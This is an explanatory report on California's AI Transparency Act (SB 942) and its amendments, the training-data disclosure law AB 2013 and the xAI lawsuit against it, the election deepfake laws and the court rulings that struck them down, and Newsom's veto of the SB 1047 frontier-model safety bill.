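# Josh Becker's SB 942 and California's 2024 AI bills

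## What SB 942 requires and how it has been amended

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, regulates generative AI, meaning software that produces images, video, sound or text on request. It requires companies that offer such software to mark the images, video and audio it produces, and to give the public a free tool for finding the marks. That year the legislature also considered bills on the data that developers use to train AI, on faked election material and on the safety of the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 942 on 19 September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill, ten days later.

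State Senator Josh Becker, a Menlo Park Democrat whose 13th Senate district is on the San Francisco Peninsula, wrote SB 942. In his office's announcement, *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, he said that people need to know whether AI made what they see, and that the law protects consumers "without stifling innovation". In his statement to the Assembly, he singled out deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show a real person's words or acts.

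Sources give different starting dates for SB 942. A note that the California Legislature attaches to the code says the act took effect on 1 January 2025 and gives 1 January 2026 as its operative date, when its duties become binding. An amendment later moved the operative date to 2 August 2026. Becker's 2024 release gives 1 January 2025 as the start, and his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives a date one day before the amended operative date.

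### The duties in the 2024 text

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) places its main duties on a "covered provider", a person or company that creates a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. The provider can be based anywhere. Products that offer only games, television, films or "interactive experiences" not made by users are exempt.

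A covered provider must give users the option to add a manifest disclosure, a label that a person can easily notice. The label must clearly and conspicuously identify the content as AI-generated and, as far as technically feasible, be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Because users choose whether to add the label, someone who intends to deceive would leave it off.

The latent disclosure is compulsory. It is a machine-readable mark that people do not see or hear, and it has to convey four pieces of information:

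- the name of the provider
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date at which the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The mark may contain these data or link to a permanent web page that does. It must be consistent with widely accepted industry standards, and the provider's own tool must be able to detect it. The four fields are required only "to the extent that it is technically feasible and reasonable".

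*California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a staff analysis of a June draft for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, treats the latent disclosure as far more important than the visible one. That draft included a fifth field identifying which parts of the content the system had created or altered, but the final text dropped it. A news photograph with one inserted face could therefore carry the same kind of mark as a wholly synthetic scene.

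Providers have two main ways to attach such a mark. Metadata is descriptive information stored in the file alongside the picture, much as a camera records the date of a shot. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that is too faint for people to notice. Both are forms of what the act calls provenance data, which is information in a file about where it came from and how it was changed. The drafters avoided the word "watermark" so that providers could choose their own method.

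Both methods have known weaknesses, though metadata is more fragile. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. Watermarks survive more of this handling, but the committee's staff wrote in 2024 that screenshot tools, compression software and programs like Photoshop could strip them fairly easily. The same committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, repeats that passage almost word for word, so it is poor evidence of how watermarks perform now. In the 2026 analysis, Becker conceded that some marks still cannot withstand compression, added noise or deliberate attack. His statement carries more weight because he is the law's author.

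Forged watermarks are harder to deal with than removed ones. The committee's staff described how someone can run a genuine photograph through an AI system that changes nothing except to add a watermark. A real, embarrassing picture then carries apparent proof that it is fake. A watermark is therefore decent evidence that a file passed through a particular system but much weaker evidence that the scene never happened, and a missing watermark establishes very little.

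The free detection tool lets the public read the marks. Anyone must be able to upload a file or enter a link, and other software must be able to use the tool through an application programming interface (API). The tool reports data about the system that made the file but withholds data that could identify that system's user. The provider may not keep submitted files for longer than the act requires.

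The tool need only recognise the provider's own output. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, had warned the committee that AI detectors are unreliable, citing one that judged sections of the United States Constitution likely to be AI-written. The staff answered that such detectors infer authorship from style, whereas a provider knows what mark it put into its files. They added that an online provider could log a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything its system makes. However, an ordinary hash matches only an exact copy, so even cropping an image defeats it.

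The narrow scope makes the tool more reliable but less convenient, because a viewer with a suspicious video may have to try one company's tool after another. Tom Kemp, a technology policy writer quoted in Becker's 2024 release, expected the API requirement to lead outsiders to build a range of tools. Those tools could run the checks together.

None of these duties apply to text. The act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that generate text, but the marking and detection rules cover only images, video and audio. The June draft also covered "other digital content". The committee's staff thought marking text was not yet feasible at scale, and pointed out that readers could take the phrase to include text. The final version removed the phrase.

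A provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The staff presented this as a light-touch approach to open-source AI, whose code anyone can download and change. The rule doesn't technically prevent a licensee from removing the marks, and enforcement depends on the provider finding out.

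The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. Counted by days alone, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest AI companies. The total could be much higher if each unmarked image counts as a further violation, which the act does not specify.

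### One image from creation to check

When ChatGPT generates an image, OpenAI attaches two latent marks. One is signed metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that maintains an open standard for such data. Software can use the signature to detect later tampering. The other is SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* explains that users can also ask for a visible watermark in the prompt.

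The picture spreads, and a reporter uploads a copy to OpenAI's public verification page. A newsroom could send the same file through the API. In the sample reply in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the metadata check returns "detected", with OpenAI as the issuer, "gpt-image" as the model and a generation time of 18:34:12 on 27 July 2026. The watermark check returns "not_detected", so the two checks can give different results for the same file.

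That reply has counterparts to three of the act's four fields, although "gpt-image" has no version number, and it does not show the unique identifier. The file may well contain more than the reply displays, so the sample is not enough to determine whether the mark itself meets the act's requirements.

If the reporter had saved a screenshot, the metadata would probably be gone and the tool could check only the watermark. If the watermark were too degraded to detect, the tool would return "not_detected" for both. OpenAI tells users to treat this result as an absence of evidence, because the picture might still come from ChatGPT or from another company's system that the tool does not cover.

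### The three-step plan

All this leaves viewers to do the checking, and the Assembly committee regarded SB 942 as the start of a larger effort, for which its staff set out three steps. AI companies would mark everything their systems make, makers of cameras and recorders would mark genuine recordings, and social media platforms would display both kinds of mark. The steps depend on one another. Once most genuine recordings carry a mark, people have some reason to doubt a file without one, and platform labels reach people who would never upload a file to a detection tool.

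SB 942 took only the first of the three steps. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks attempted all three in the same session with AB 3211, which would have required watermarks specifically, while SB 942 left the method open. According to LegiScan's *CA AB3211*, platforms would also have had to label content as being of unknown provenance when they could not detect its provenance data, and to make the users who uploaded it disclose whether it was synthetic. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported the bill, but it died in the Senate in August 2024.

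Wicks introduced another bill, AB 853, the next year, and LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists Becker as a co-sponsor. Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025. It added the two missing steps to Becker's act and delayed its operative date to 2 August 2026, the day similar European rules began to apply.

ComplexDiscovery's *California’s AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe’s Article 50* (2026) sets out the new duties, which take effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data and let users inspect it, and may not knowingly strip it. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer systems that omit the required marks. From 1 January 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default mark what they capture. AB 3211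 would also have banned tools designed to remove provenance data, and AB 853 did not revive that ban.

Wicks's AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), which became law on 30 September 2026, revised the platform rules before they began to apply. A platform's interface must reliably indicate when provenance data identify content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device. The ban on stripping provenance data now extends to files that users download. Platforms may ignore any mark that neither follows nor works with a widely adopted standard.

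### The first weeks of compliance

The providers' duties began on 2 August 2026. An early test by the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS covered thirteen companies whose traffic exceeded the California threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool. Only one of the other companies' tools recognised every image made by its own company's AI, which is more troubling than the missing tools because a company's own output was supposed to be easy to recognise.

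Other evidence from those weeks is more limited. ComplexDiscovery relayed a press report that no content credentials or watermark could be found in Midjourney's images, but cautioned that a missing mark does not by itself establish a violation. Meta and Google did not answer reporters who asked whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). In August, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first enforcement action.

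### What SB 1000 changed

Becker had already introduced a substantial revision, SB 1000. The Senate passed it by 33 votes to 1, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It took effect at once. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, differs in several places from the June version that the committee's staff analysed. The main changes for providers are these:

| | 2024 text | After SB 1000 |
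|---|---|---|
| Covered provider | Over one million monthly users | No minimum number of users |
| Manifest disclosure | Provider must offer it | No duty |
| Latent disclosure | On content the system created | On content the system created or altered, except by minor modification |
| Data fields | Four | The same four, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
| Public tool | Provider's own "detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool", which a third party may run |
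| Entertainment exemption | Games, television, streaming, films, interactive experiences | Games only |

Without the user threshold, the law also covers very small developers. A student who builds an image generator and opens it to the public in California must now apply the same marks as Google. Developers may rely on a third party's tool, which makes compliance easier and may also help some of the companies in Indicator's test. TechNet, an industry association, had asked for an exemption for systems sold to businesses, but the final text doesn't include one.

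The loss of the visible label drew the clearest objection. Becker argued that such labels create a "binary signal" that leads viewers to infer, rightly or not, that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group that backed SB 942, replied that manifest disclosures "remain the most accessible way" for consumers to learn where content came from.

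Becker's argument is strong against the 2024 rule in particular, because each user decided whether to add the label, so the content most likely to deceive was the least likely to carry it. But CITED has a point about timing, since a person scrolling through a feed may see no sign of a latent mark until the platform duties begin in January 2027. AB 3211 would have addressed Becker's worry differently, by labelling the unmarked content too. The 2027 rules keep a milder version of that idea by requiring platforms to make available whether a file carries provenance data.

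Under SB 1000, marks must now also comply or be interoperable with widely recognised standards, which should help platforms read them. Becker told the committee that SB 942 required neither consistency nor interoperability with widely adopted standards. This was a slight overstatement, because the 2024 text did require marks to be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards". It did not require interoperability, though, and a platform may ignore a mark that its software cannot read.

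The exception for minor modifications covers cropping, resizing, sharpening, colour changes and similar edits. It helps limit false alarms, since a provider no longer has to mark a real photograph that its system only brightened. CITED wanted this part of the bill refined as well.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the longer procedure that replaces automatic revocation for licensees. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the marking function has 72 hours to end the licensee's access or send a notice. A licensee that receives the notice then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports doing neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General. Providers have no duty to monitor their licensees, so someone who strips the marking from a downloaded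 model unnoticed may never face this process.

SB 1000 adds an exemption, until 1 January 2029, for systems designed mainly as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had told the committee that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices as a substitute for natural speech. Marking that speech as synthetic would misdescribe it and could reveal a disability. Providers that falsely claim assistive status face a penalty of $50,000 per violation. After the exemption ends, the latent disclosure must state whether the system is assistive technology, which could again reveal a disability.

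SB 1000 keeps the general penalty at $5,000, but a civil action brought before the bill took effect cannot continue if the conduct is lawful under the new text. The duty to offer visible labels was in force for less than two months, and no suit from that period can now enforce it.

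## Training-data disclosure and election deepfake laws beside SB 942

SB 942 was part of a large package. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives a total of 17 generative AI bills signed in the 30 days to 29 September 2024 but, without explanation, lists 18. Several of the bills regulate very little. AB 2885 gives California law a common definition of AI, and SB 1288, one of three bills by Becker on the list, sets up a working group on AI in schools. Going by the office's one-line summaries, only SB 942 and AB 2013 place duties on companies specifically because they build generative AI.

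AB 2013 requires disclosure about the data used to train an AI system, and SB 942 regulates the system's output. Three election laws regulate particular content that people publish, whatever software they used to make it.

| Law | What it regulates | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | AI output | Companies that offer generative AI | Mark files and provide a tool that reads the marks |
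| AB 2013 | Training data | Developers of generative AI | Publish a summary of the datasets |
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on platforms | Large online platforms | Remove or label them |
| AB 2839 | Election deepfakes | Anyone who distributes them | Do not knowingly distribute them |
| AB 2355 | Political advertisements | Campaign committees | Disclose the use of AI |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on sexually explicit deepfakes the same day as SB 942. According to his office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), SB 926 makes it a crime to create and distribute certain sexually explicit deepfakes, and SB 981 requires social media platforms to block and remove those that victims report.

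### What AB 2013 requires

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote AB 2013, which Newsom signed on 28 September 2024. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. Several concern origin, such as who owns each dataset, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the data were collected. Others concern content, including the number and types of data points and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also explain how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

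The training-data disclosure duty took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 1 January 2022. A developer must publish the disclosure before releasing a new system or a substantial update, and retraining or fine-tuning a model can count as a substantial update (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). People who substantially modify someone else's model for public use also count as developers.

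AB 2013 has no minimum number of users and no general exemption for open models. It also covers systems that produce only text, which SB 942's marking rules leave out. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and national security, military or defence systems available only to federal bodies.

AB 2013 has no penalty clause. An Assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and the state Justice Department asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. The cost of a poor training-data summary is therefore harder to predict than the cost of violating SB 942, which is fixed at $5,000 per violation.

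Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model learned from one of her drawings. A summary may name a dataset and the period of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's disclosure sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. That is too general to tell the illustrator whether her drawing was used. Opponents of the law can also cite this lack of detail, because the state has to show that the information is useful to the public.

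### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes xAI's three claims against AB 2013. xAI argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation, violating the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, and that it compelled speech, violating the First Amendment. xAI also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague because the text does not define "dataset" or "data point".

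On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against the company while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because the state had not ruled out acting against it. But he found its trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way.

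The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Courts in the region generally apply strict scrutiny when a state makes a company disclose information directly to the public, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Bernal treated the summaries required by AB 2013 as commercial speech, which has weaker protection, because they help people choose between competing AI models.

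Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The more lenient test, from the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, applies to factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome. Bernal was inclined to think AB 2013 met that description, but the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He therefore applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

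xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test but not a likelihood, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy show. Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. However, he allowed that later evidence might show them to be of limited use or the law to be broader than it needed to be. His ruling is therefore modest support for disclosure laws in general, since it rests largely on what xAI failed to show at an early stage.

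He also treated vagueness provisionally, finding that the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough for the moment and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. He did not decide whether the law distinguishes data used in "training" from data used in "development".

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July 2026 the state told the court that AB 2013 concerned "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state's side. Its page on the case, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. xAI replied that even a partial account of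 its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

At the oral argument on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The question is awkward for the state because the twelve topics are only a minimum, so the text sets no clear limit. Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

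### Three election laws

Newsom signed the election laws on 17 September 2024, less than 50 days before the general election. *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) presents them together, but they bind different people.

AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, applies to online platforms with at least one million users in California. According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed by the company that runs the social network X, a platform has 36 hours to respond when a California resident reports a suspected deepfake. If the content meets the law's conditions, the platform must remove or label it within 72 hours of the report. The removal requirement begins 120 days before an election, and the labelling requirement begins six months before. Candidates and officials can ask a court to order compliance,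 but the law gives no remedy to a user whose lawful post the platform wrongly removes.

AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, targeted people who distribute deceptive election content. California already barred people from knowingly distributing certain material of this kind in the 60 days before a vote. AB 2839 extended that period to 120 days and also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, anyone who received such content could seek damages, even from someone who had only republished it. The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer that the content had been manipulated.

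AB 2355, by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, requires political committees to disclose when an advertisement contains images, audio or video generated or substantially altered by AI. It does not ban such advertisements. The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign regulator, enforces the rule.

### Kohls v. Bonta and the X Corp. case

Christopher Kohls makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan. One of his videos used AI to make Kamala Harris appear to call herself a "diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Musk reposted it, and Newsom said such a video "should be illegal". Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the election laws. X Corp., the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble also sued, and the court joined their cases to his, according to *The Persuasion Lab* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

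On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against AB 2839, so the law was in force for about two weeks of the 2024 campaign. He issued final rulings on the two laws in August 2025, on different grounds.

AB 2655 failed because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 preempts, or overrides, AB 2655. In Mendez's view, whether to take down a post is a publisher's decision, and adding a label resembles editing. The California Senate's judiciary committee had expected a challenge on this ground before the bill passed.

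The judgment bars enforcement of AB 2655 against X Corp. and Rumble. The state then agreed with the remaining plaintiffs not to enforce the law against any online service with Section 230 immunity. Mendez did not rule on the First Amendment claims against the law.

California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice and so does not treat them as publishers. X Corp. answers that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's editorial choice, and that staff would still have to judge which posts met the definition. This answer is persuasive on removal but less so on labels, because a label leaves the user's post in place and adds information beside it.

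Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment on 29 August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But the law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which he treated as viewpoint discrimination. It also gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than ordinary speakers.

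Under strict scrutiny the state had to use the least restrictive means, and Mendez found several less restrictive alternatives that it had not shown to be inadequate. Candidates could already sue for defamation. A narrower law could cover only false statements about when, where or how to vote. The state could also rely on public education and fact-checking, such as the Community Notes that users write on X. California's expert had testified that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Platforms' adoption of user-written notes does not refute this, since a correction can come too late for many voters, but the state had the burden of proof. Mendez also held the law unconstitutionally vague.

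Neither judgment concerned AB 2355.

### Is marking safer than restricting speech?

*Kohls v. Bonta* and *xAI v. Bonta* suggest that a duty to mark files is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on distributing them. Neither case challenges SB 942, and neither ruling decides whether its marking rules are constitutional. The comparison with a platform's duty to remove speech is also indirect, because Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 before reaching the First Amendment.

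SB 942's marking requirement does not depend on what an image shows. A provider must mark a picture of a cat in the same way as a fake confession by a senator, so the law avoids the distinctions by topic and viewpoint that defeated AB 2839 in court. It also leaves every image available. The hidden mark depends only on whether a given system made or altered the file, which has a definite answer, whereas the election laws require someone to judge whether a reasonable person would take the file for an authentic record. According to X Corp., the state's lawyers would not say at a hearing in the Kohls litigation whether the Harris parody counted as materially deceptive, and argued only that one could see it either way.

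Supporters of SB 942 can also cite Mendez, who preferred tools that help the public identify misleading content to laws that suppress it. A free tool for reading marks is close to what he preferred.

But a required mark is still compelled speech. In his 2024 order, Mendez objected to AB 2839 partly because it compelled speech, so a requirement to add information is not automatically acceptable. Bernal applied a more lenient test to AB 2013 because its summaries inform people who are choosing an AI product. SB 942's marks mostly serve people who later come across a picture and may never use the system that made it. A court might therefore decline to treat the marks as commercial speech, particularly when they appear in a political cartoon. Strict scrutiny would then apply, making the law easier for a provider to challenge.

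The mark's content helps the state here because it consists of facts about the provider's product, such as the company's name and the time of creation, and a viewer of the cartoon does not see it. The artist does not have to repeat the state's opinion of the work. The visible label that SB 1000 dropped would have been a more obvious target for a challenge. The marking duty looks considerably safer than AB 2839, but less certain to survive than the contrast between "adding" and "removing" suggests.

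The platform rules that AB 853 added to SB 942 may be more vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge than the rules for AI companies. Section 230 protects a service from liability for content that someone else provides, and a social network that hosts an AI-generated image can argue much more convincingly that it had no part in creating it than the company whose system generated it. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez that labelling a post is a publisher's decision, platforms could make a similar argument against the duty to display provenance data. The state could answer that displaying data already in a file requires less judgment than deciding whether a video is deceptive.

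### One fake video under each law

Suppose someone posts a fake video on a large social network eight weeks before an election. The video shows a candidate for governor admitting to taking bribes, and the poster presents it as real.

If the person who posted the video made it with a large company's tool, a reporter can use that company's verification tool to learn that its system made or altered the video, as long as the latent disclosure has survived. SB 942 does not require anyone to take the video down.

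The result changes if someone made the file with an open model on a home computer. If the model is publicly available in California, its developer has the same duty to mark output, but the person running it may be able to delete the code that adds the mark without the developer finding out. The large company's tool would find no mark of its own, so the reporter would learn almost nothing. The 2027 platform rules would not help much, because a platform cannot display provenance data that the file lacks.

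AB 2013 gives the reporter little help in either case, because the training data summaries that both developers must publish describe datasets and cannot identify a particular video. The home user would not have to publish a summary for a fine-tuned model kept private, but releasing it to the public could make the user a developer who must.

AB 2655 and AB 2839 cover the video whichever software the poster used. Eight weeks is 56 days, which is within the 120-day period in both laws. Under AB 2655, a resident could report the video, and the network would have to remove it within 72 hours if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the video met the definition. Under AB 2839, the candidate or anyone else who received the video could sue the poster. But AB 2655 is now unenforceable against platforms with Section 230 immunity, and AB 2839 is unenforceable against the poster. The marking law is still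 in force, but it works best when the poster uses a commercial tool and leaves the mark alone.

AB 2355 applies only if a political committee uses the video in an advertisement. The committee would then have to disclose the use of AI, whichever tool it used, and the Fair Political Practices Commission could go to court to make it comply. A private individual who posts the video on a personal account has no such duty. The candidate could still sue that person for defamation, but a court would be unlikely to decide the case before election day.

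## Why Newsom signed SB 942 and vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 went further than the other 2024 bills because it could have stopped a company from releasing an AI model. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful models. Several of Newsom's reasons for vetoing it apply equally to SB 942, which he had signed ten days earlier.

### What SB 1047 would have required

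The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Such models mostly did not exist yet, according to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*.

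The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

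Under SB 1047, a developer would have to protect a covered model against theft and misuse before training began, and be able to shut it down promptly. It would also have to write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General and could not retaliate against whistleblowers.

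The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. Courts could also award damages. Wiener said the Attorney General would pursue only catastrophic harms, but the text allowed the state to seek a court order over any violation.

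Under SB 1047, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, including yearly updates to the computing thresholds. The Governor would have chosen five of the members.

The Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported SB 1047, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter in its favour. Meta, OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Roll Call also lists Google and the open-source software organisation Mozilla as opponents. Supporters argued that the bill would mostly require the testing and safety planning that leading developers had already promised voluntarily, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024).

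### Size as a measure of risk

Newsom appears to have issued no signing message for SB 942. His office's press release does not mention one, and his only quotation in it is about deepfakes, especially sexually explicit ones, which two other bills addressed. His reasons for signing SB 942 must therefore be inferred from that release and his veto message on SB 1047.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to basing SB 1047's threshold on cost and computation. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

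SB 942 also had a size threshold, but it was based on the number of users. A fake from an image generator with 50,000 users can deceive people just as well as one from ChatGPT, and viewers used to seeing marks might trust the unmarked fake more. Newsom's best reply is that the number of users is closer to the harm, because popular generators make more of the images people see. Computation measures a developer's effort, and a fixed amount of it produces more capability as training methods improve. The distinction is fair, but it does not answer the point about false security. Newsom later signed SB 1000, which removed the user threshold.

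SB 1047's yearly updates would have only partly met Newsom's objection. Regulators could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but the $100 million minimum was fixed apart from inflation, so they could never have extended the bill to a cheap, specialised model. Newsom was right about this gap, but it is a better reason to amend the threshold than to have no safety duties for the largest models.

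### Where a system is used

Newsom also complained that SB 1047 didn't take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

SB 942 also applies regardless of setting, and covers harmless images along with deceptive ones. Newsom could reply that when a system makes an image, nobody knows where it will end up, and that an automatic mark costs very little.

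The argument about unknown uses supports Wiener's position equally well, because a developer training a general model cannot know whether a user will later ask it for a recipe or for help with a pathogen. The settings Newsom listed also don't cover the bill's worst cases well, because someone who wanted to build a weapon could do the research at home with an ordinary chatbot.

The argument about cost is better. SB 1047 would have required audits, detailed protocols and senior staff to oversee them, and its release ban would have kept a model's harmless functions off the market along with the dangerous ones. Still, "basic functions" misleadingly describes what the bill regulated. The bill set no standards for how a model summarises an email, and its tests concerned only critical harms.

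### Evidence of harm and evidence for the remedy

Newsom said SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably meaning a study of how models' abilities are developing. Eight House Democrats from California had made a related complaint in a letter of 15 August, quoted by Roll Call, that the methods for understanding and reducing AI safety risks were "still in their infancy".

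Industry had said much the same about SB 942, but Newsom still signed it. In a letter of 9 April 2024, TechNet (2024) called the bill's marking rules "technologically premature" and cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken every watermarking method then available and had also inserted fake watermarks into images.

He could answer that the harm was well documented even if the remedy was doubtful. The California Legislature's analysis for an April hearing cites sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift and fake nude images of schoolgirls. SB 942 also required some features only as far as they were technically feasible.

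The evidence for SB 1047 was roughly the reverse, since no AI model was known to have caused a catastrophe, but testing, cybersecurity and written safety plans were familiar remedies. If Newsom meant evidence of harm, he treated the two bills consistently. But he also wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and before one happens the best evidence is likely to come from tests of new models. SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests and record the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It would also have required them to consider guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal body whose work Newsom cited as a better-informed approach.

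### Known and hypothetical risks

Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed to address "specific, known risks". He had made a similar argument on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference, where he signed the election deepfake laws on stage and asked, "what are the demonstrable risks of AI and what are the hypothetical risks?" He described the bills he signed that day as "surgical". In their letter a month earlier, the House Democrats had drawn nearly the same contrast, giving misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes as examples of demonstrable risks.

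This reason best explains his different treatment of SB 942, since deepfakes had already hurt identifiable people. Even so, a law that requires marking every image a system makes is not narrowly targeted. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom signs AI watermark, affordable housing bills* (2024) calls SB 942 the country's most extensive law on watermarking AI content.

By Newsom's own account, some of the risks SB 1047 covered were not hypothetical. His veto message lists threats to critical infrastructure among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that other bills addressed, and attacks on infrastructure were one of the critical harms in SB 1047. He could reply that the bill dealt with much larger attacks than any yet seen, but a more severe version of a known risk is harder to dismiss than a purely speculative danger.

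### Open source and liability

At Dreamforce, Newsom also worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills*). Many startups build on free models such as Meta's Llama. Meta and the startups argued that developers would stop releasing such models, or leave the state, if they could be held liable for what other people did with them.

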